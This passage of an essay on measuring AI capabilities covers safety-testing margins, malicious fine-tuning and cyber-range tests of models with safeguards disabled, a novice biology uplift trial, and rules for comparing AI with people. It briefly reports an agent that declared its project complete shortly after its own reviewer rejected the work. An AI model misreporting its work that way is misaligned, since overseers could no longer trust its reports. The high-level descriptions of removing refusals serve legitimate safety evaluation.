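With the same test result, a model passes if the developer keeps it behind an interface and fails if the developer publishes its parameters. The outcome depends just as much on the expected gain from new techniques. If they added 1.5 points a month, the model behind the interface would reach 57 and fail too. Retesting every three months would lower that figure to 52.5, so frequent tests can partly replace a wide margin. They can't do so for published parameters, because the developer can't act on a bad result.

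Anthropic's 2023 policy set a numerical margin and measured capability in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute a model would have needed without later improvements in method. Warning tests were supposed to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level, and Anthropic would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold.

Suppose the dangerous level is 120 units, so the warning level is 20. A model just below 20 passes the test and could be just below 80 by the next one. The dangerous level is then only about 1.5 times higher. If the testers had missed an improvement worth more than a 1.5-fold increase in training compute, the model could already be dangerous when the warning came. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a fivefold increase.

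The same policy covered abilities that better elicitation could bring out for less than 1% of the model's training cost. This limit is clear, but it should depend on the attackers' budget rather than the developer's. It would be $100,000 for a model that cost $10 million to train and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion, even if the same attackers had the same amount to spend on either.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both numbers with a requirement to match attackers' likely efforts and to forecast later gains informally. It said the science wasn't mature enough to set a precise margin. Anthropic (2026), a log of policy changes, records that the company's tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold margin and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic considered the risk of a large underestimate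 low. It also raised the maximum time between routine tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed elicitation, a drawback of frequent testing that the invented example leaves out.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds rather than a fixed number. They are set to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and the company can adjust them or test more often if progress is fast. It says this is because outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them. AI research is an exception, because the company doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff. For that threshold, it can use how much AI is speeding up its own work as evidence.

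### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the rule for published parameters before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on contest challenges in a programming environment.

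The fine-tuned models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. Compared with models whose parameters were already public, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss's parameters.

Testing the fine-tuned gpt-oss gives much better evidence than testing the model as released, because anyone who downloaded it could have removed its refusals and trained it further. The comparison with o3 is also informative, even though o3 didn't get the same training. If o3 was below the threshold as tested, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker on the same tests, then gpt-oss was probably below it too.

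The study can't cover everything people have since learned to do with the model. Two months after the release, Samadi and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b and a large sampling harness to reach a gold-medal score at the informatics olympiad. Competitive programming isn't a dangerous capability, but the result shows how quickly outsiders can get more from a published model.

Comparing a new model only with those already available can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten releases increases a dangerous capability by 5%, which may look harmless, the total increase is 63%. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry. A developer therefore also needs a fixed threshold, which OpenAI provided by using o3's rating.

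### Breaking into a simulated company network

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network, or cyber range, without human help in every run that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done this. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which even a poorly funded attacker could afford.

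The result depends on the test conditions, which AISI stated. It had turned off the models' safeguards, as it should when estimating what someone who had stolen or jailbroken them could do. An ordinary customer would face refusals and monitoring. The task was also easier because nobody was defending the network during the attack and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But AISI had hardened the network and hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research.

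AISI says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model can qualify for that rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. The test is better evidence for the first ability than the second, because it used one simulated network.

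Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category. So a perfect record on one network doesn't mean that the model can break into every system. If the threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards, the lack of defenders is a more serious limitation than the lack of refusals, because real attackers can sometimes remove a model's refusals but would usually still face a company's security staff.

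### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model's score alone can't show whether it would help a person do something they couldn't do before. For thresholds about helping beginners, the relevant quantity is

uplift = people's success rate with the model − similar people's success rate without it

Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested experiments of this kind, with participants about as skilled as real attackers. In these experiments, the human baseline is a group of people working without the model, rather than experts doing the same task.

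*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Fewer than ten people in total completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

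The novices had to do their own elicitation. A beginner may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer, even when the model could have given good advice to someone with more experience. If the threshold concerns unaided beginners, the trial should include these failures in what it measures. But the trial may understate the risk if a more skilled person could give beginners a ready-made harness or a fine-tuned model. A fuller trial would add a third group with the best assistant that specialists could prepare. The result is also specific to models that are now well over a year old.

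### Does maximal elicitation exaggerate the risk?

One criticism is that these tests don't reflect how most people use models, since few users fine-tune them, run them for hours with expert harnesses or get past their safeguards. Even a very capable model can't supply materials or practical skill, as the laboratory trial illustrates. Overestimates can also do harm, because a developer that restricts a model after an alarming test may keep it from security engineers and medical researchers who would use it well.

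The usual reply is that average behaviour is the wrong guide to rare disasters. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million is willing and able to misuse it seriously, 100 people could do so. Testing how everyone else uses the model would reveal almost nothing about those 100. Expert methods also become easier to use over time, as developers turn expert harnesses into standard products and people share what they have built.

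This reply justifies eliciting the model's capability thoroughly, but not treating the resulting score as the probability of harm. OpenAI's framework separates the two by testing capability with refusals removed, then assessing whether safeguards would stop people from using that capability. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly distinguished what a model knew from what people could get from it under realistic conditions. A model with a high capability score needs safeguards, but releasing it may still be reasonable if those safeguards test well.

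The criticism is strongest when testers spend more than any plausible attacker would, or supply the dangerous knowledge themselves. If specialists fine-tune a model on detailed instructions they wrote, its success may show only that it can repeat them. Anyone with those instructions could have used them without the model. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology partly addresses this by counting only help beyond what people could get from tools available in 2021. Testers can apply the same idea to elicitation by giving a group of people the adaptation materials but not the model, and measuring how much the model adds.

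## Which rule for allowing adaptation is fairest?

How much adaptation to allow when comparing AI and people depends on whether the aim is to understand a system, decide whether to use it or judge how dangerous it could be. Many disputes arise because someone applies a rule that suits one of these aims to a claim about another. Five rules have serious defenders, and each gives absurd results if taken to an extreme.

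### Only what an untrained person gets

ARC Prize has the strictest rule. Its *ARC-AGI-3* report treats general intelligence as the ability to handle problems that a system was "not specifically designed or trained for". Any help aimed at a test of that ability makes the test invalid, so the model should take it with no more test-specific preparation than a person seeing it for the first time.

This rule is good for studying how a system handles unfamiliar problems, because it keeps the designers' ideas out of the score. It is a poor rule for testing skilled work. A surgeon without instruments would fail a test of surgery, but that wouldn't show that surgeons can't operate. ARC Prize can reply that people solved its games without any instruments. That is a sound defence of the rule for puzzles, but it limits the rule to tasks an untrained person can do.

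The tester also has to decide which abilities a person has without training. ARC Prize now publishes two scores because people disagree about whether those abilities include memory from one move to the next.

### Equal preparation for everyone

Lampinen's argument about nested sentences supports a different rule, that models should get demonstrations if people get practice trials. Otherwise, a gap in scores may reflect only who understood the task. Train-before-test applies the same idea to comparisons between models. Equal preparation is most useful to researchers, who want to separate differences in ability from differences in what each test-taker was told.

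The same preparation can affect a human and an AI very differently. If a child and a calculator both get an hour of arithmetic lessons, the calculator will score higher even though the lessons taught it nothing. A tester could instead prepare each side until it stops improving, but that might take an hour for one and a year for the other. It seems more workable to give both sides the same help understanding the task, such as examples of a good answer, but no training to improve their skill.

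Even then, the rule doesn't help an employer much. Someone choosing between an experienced bookkeeper and an AI system has no reason to care whether they had the same training.

### The best result anyone can get

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend best-case testing as an early warning, because what AI can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be common. They therefore want testers to help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as the puzzles that websites use to block bots.

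In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, because it had forgotten where some login details were. Development accounted for only $25 of the roughly $1,000 cost. The rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that one success is weak evidence of reliability, and that human help can make it hard to tell who achieved it. They recommend documenting every intervention and, where possible, reporting the success rate per dollar.

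Without a limit on help, this rule would credit a model with arithmetic it had passed to a calculator. It would also credit ARC Prize's replay program, which copies human moves, with mastering 25 games. A budget rules out the worst of these cases, and in safety tests the budget is the amount a likely attacker could spend. The best-case result gives an employer a hint of what may be possible next year, but it is a poor guide to what to buy now.

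### The conditions of actual use

OpenAI took this position in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, arguing that a test should match how people use its models. A score is a useful prediction only if the test resembles the situation it is meant to predict. Under this rule, the surgeon is tested with instruments and the model with its usual memory and tools, so an employer can compare the two directly.

But people use the same model in very different ways. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. In most of them, the agent had to find and operate a specialist program. They tried 432 configurations on each task, varying the model, the time limit, the use of reasoning, the instructions to check answers and the information supplied. That information ranged from the task description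 alone to the description plus a full recipe.

The information had a larger effect than the time limit or the size of the model. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. So two customers with the same model could reasonably disagree about whether it can do the job. The agents ran on three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model. Stronger models might depend less on the recipe.

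A tester can deal with this variety by saying which users the test represents, but the rule still makes competence depend on users' habits. If most people used a chess program only to look up the rules, a test under typical conditions would rate it a poor player. Attackers aren't typical users, so the rule is also unsuitable for estimating the most harm a system could do.

### Equal time or equal money

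*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that budgets should be matched and disclosed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an improvement came from a better method or more spending. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an Alignment Forum post about software engineering, proposes giving an AI system a budget of between 1% and 100% of what a person would cost, depending on the task. METR's joelbkr makes a similar suggestion. Tying the budget to human cost suits an employer with a fixed sum to spend on either a person or an AI system.

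Equal time limits and equal budgets can favour opposite sides. In *Buildrix* (2026), a test with eight building-engineering tasks, agents scored an average of 78 and engineers 84. The agents averaged nine minutes per run, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours per task. If both had been stopped after nine minutes, the engineers would have completed little of the work.

Giving both sides equal money would instead favor the agents. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. For the price of one person's attempt, an agent could have made about 26 attempts with GPT-4o or 10 with Claude Sonnet 4. If two contestants are equally good but one gets ten independent tries and the other gets one, the first will produce the best result 10 times out of 11. Someone would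 also have to be paid to pick out the best result, though.

### RE-Bench and the lead that changed hands

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, is a well-known example of how the time limit can determine whether AI systems or people do better. It consists of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its AI Index, reports that the top AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the AI systems.

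*PaperBench* (2025) found a similar pattern when people and AI tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in the field attempted four papers. OpenAI's o1 led at first but mostly levelled off after an hour, and people pulled ahead after 24 hours. People may have started slowly because they were reading the paper.

Later models do far better on RE-Bench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which compiles METR's published run logs, o1-preview succeeded about 1% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. But these are pass rates, so they don't show whether Opus 4.6 would beat experts who had 32 hours to maximize their scores.

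The best recent comparison by time is *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), by Liu, Mang and colleagues. They used programming contests that last 10 to 14 days and have no known perfect answer, so entrants can keep improving. On one contest, they rated agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 for up to 72 hours and compared them with the records of past entrants at the same elapsed time. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while the top ten human entrants kept improving for days and overtook both.

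Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem in a way that current agents don't. It probably is, but choosing a contest's top finishers also selects for people who improved late. These entrants were far from typical professionals, and the agents predate GPT-6 Astra.

An equal budget doesn't guarantee that each side uses it equally well, and the agents could have used theirs better. On a separate packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three independent sessions instead of using them all in one long session. This raised the agent's rating by 264 points, which corresponds to producing the better solution about 82% of the time.

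### Do the engineers count?

Suppose an engineer spends weeks building a harness for one kind of job. Under the untrained-person rule, that labour is outside help, so the tester should exclude the harness. Under the actual-use rule, the harness is part of the system the employer is paying for. An equal-cost comparison has to include the cost of building it.

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, list human labour as a cost of an AI system alongside data, software and computing. They separate what someone pays once to create the system from what each use adds:

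average cost per job = one-time cost / number of jobs + cost of each job

In an invented case, the engineer spends 100 hours adapting the AI system at $100 an hour, each job then costs $2 to run, and a person would charge $25 per job. Over 100 jobs, the AI system costs $102 per job, about four times as much as the person. It becomes cheaper than the person at 435 jobs, and over 10,000 jobs it costs $3 per job. A large firm with many jobs can therefore easily afford adaptation that would be too expensive for a small firm.

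This settles how to price the labour, but not who deserves credit for the result. Nobody deducts the work of medical-school teachers from a surgeon's score, because the surgeon can treat patients the teachers never saw. An engineer's work should likewise count towards the system's competence to the extent that the gain carries over to new tasks, whereas a harness that works only on the test mostly reflects the engineer's competence.

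Help during the test is easier to overlook. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) quotes a public leaderboard's note that people prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. Giving humans and AI the same time limit doesn't account for this kind of supervision. The prompts may have mattered a lot, since the agents in the paper's two case studies stopped with more than half their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work.

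### Reporting a curve instead of one number

Since the rules differ largely in how much help they allow, a tester can report scores at several levels of adaptation and let readers choose. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommended in 2018 that papers report the whole range of performance and resource use a method covers. They point out that two techniques often suit different resources, without either being better. *cua-speedrun* (2026) does this for computer-operating agents by plotting scores against both time and money. For instance, one setup with GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% for about one cent per task.

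A curve can show changes in the lead that a single score would hide. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of tasks after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook it after about 31 minutes and finished ahead, 67.1% to 63.1%, at more than twice the cost per task. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), raising the time limit from 45 minutes to 180 nearly tripled one agent's score and changed which of three sets of tasks it did best on.

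Ideally, each point on a curve should come from a separate run. The *ScienceIDE* figures come from hour-long runs, and an agent told it has an hour may work differently from one told it has ten minutes. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that an agent's performance after the same elapsed time varied considerably with the total time it had been told it would get. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped work on an aircraft-design task after about an hour, although its stated limit was four hours.

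The following table shows what a report could look like. The numbers are invented, and the range covers five runs of the model or five people.

| Test-taker | Preparation for this task | Time limit | Running cost per task | Score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, plain instruction | None | 1 hour | $1 | 40 (36–43) |
| Model X, general harness | None | 1 hour | $3 | 47 (44–50) |
| Model X, general harness | None | 8 hours | $20 | 50 (47–54) |
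| Model X, harness built for the task | 100 hours of engineering | 1 hour | $4 | 60 (57–62) |
| People new to the work | 20-minute tutorial | 1 hour | $50 | 30 (18–41) |
| People new to the work | 20-minute tutorial | 8 hours | $400 | 52 (39–64) |
| People who do this job | None | 1 hour | $80 | 55 (46–63) |

Someone interested in first encounters with a task would compare the plain model with newcomers who had an hour, and find the model ahead, 40 to 30. An employer with a general harness would find experienced staff ahead, 55 to 47. An employer with enough work to justify 100 hours of engineering would find the model ahead, 60 to 55. A safety tester would start from the model's 60 and ask how much an attacker could add.

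Five runs per row is a reasonable minimum for agents. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some identical runs but not in others, and they estimated that a reliable comparison needs about five runs. The table lists the engineers' hours separately from the running cost so that readers can spread those hours over their own number of jobs.

### What academic papers disclose

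Most published evaluations fall far short of this. For their audit *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and updated in September, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in areas such as medicine, law and coding, and could read the full text of 4,766.

| What the paper should state | Share of full-text papers that stated it |
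|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, if the model had it | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, if it could use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Papers usually name a model, but they don't always give its version. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues in which 96.9% of 159 papers in leading medical journals gave the model version. In their own, broader sample, they classed the best model in each of 810 papers from 2025 as GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the rest gave only the name "ChatGPT".

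The typical paper also tested an outdated model. On Epoch AI's capability index, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading public model at the estimated time of the test, a larger gap than the roughly eight points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general.

The size of the lag is uncertain. Most papers don't give a test date, so the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The data may also contain errors, because a language model extracted them and people checked only a sample. The disclosure rates matter more here than the lag, and they are so low that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion. The audit shows that readers often can't tell which system and conditions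 the results describe, not that the results are wrong.

### Is full reporting too expensive?

Testing at several budgets can be expensive. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of one full run of PaperBench's 20 tasks at about $832 and says this limits repeated testing. At that price, five runs at each of five budgets would cost $20,800 per model, before paying any human test-takers. If journals required scores at every budget, wealthy laboratories might be the only ones able to publish evaluations.

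That is a good argument against requiring a full curve from everyone, but not against disclosure. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and estimate that reporting its three core items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. Researchers already know these three items, which are the exact model version, the level of capability their paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on.

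Testers can also save money by testing in stages. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined successive halving, which tries every candidate on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones and spends the rest of the money on those that remain. On a software benchmark, this method met the paper's target for choosing a good, affordable agent at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything, assuming the tester knows in advance what each task will cost. The method is meant for picking an agent rather than drawing a curve, but a similar approach could find the few budgets at which the verdict might change.

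Most evaluations would be much better if they reported two scores, one with a plain instruction and one with the best preparation the intended user could manage. A group that can test only one configuration can still describe it exactly and limit its conclusions to that system under those conditions.
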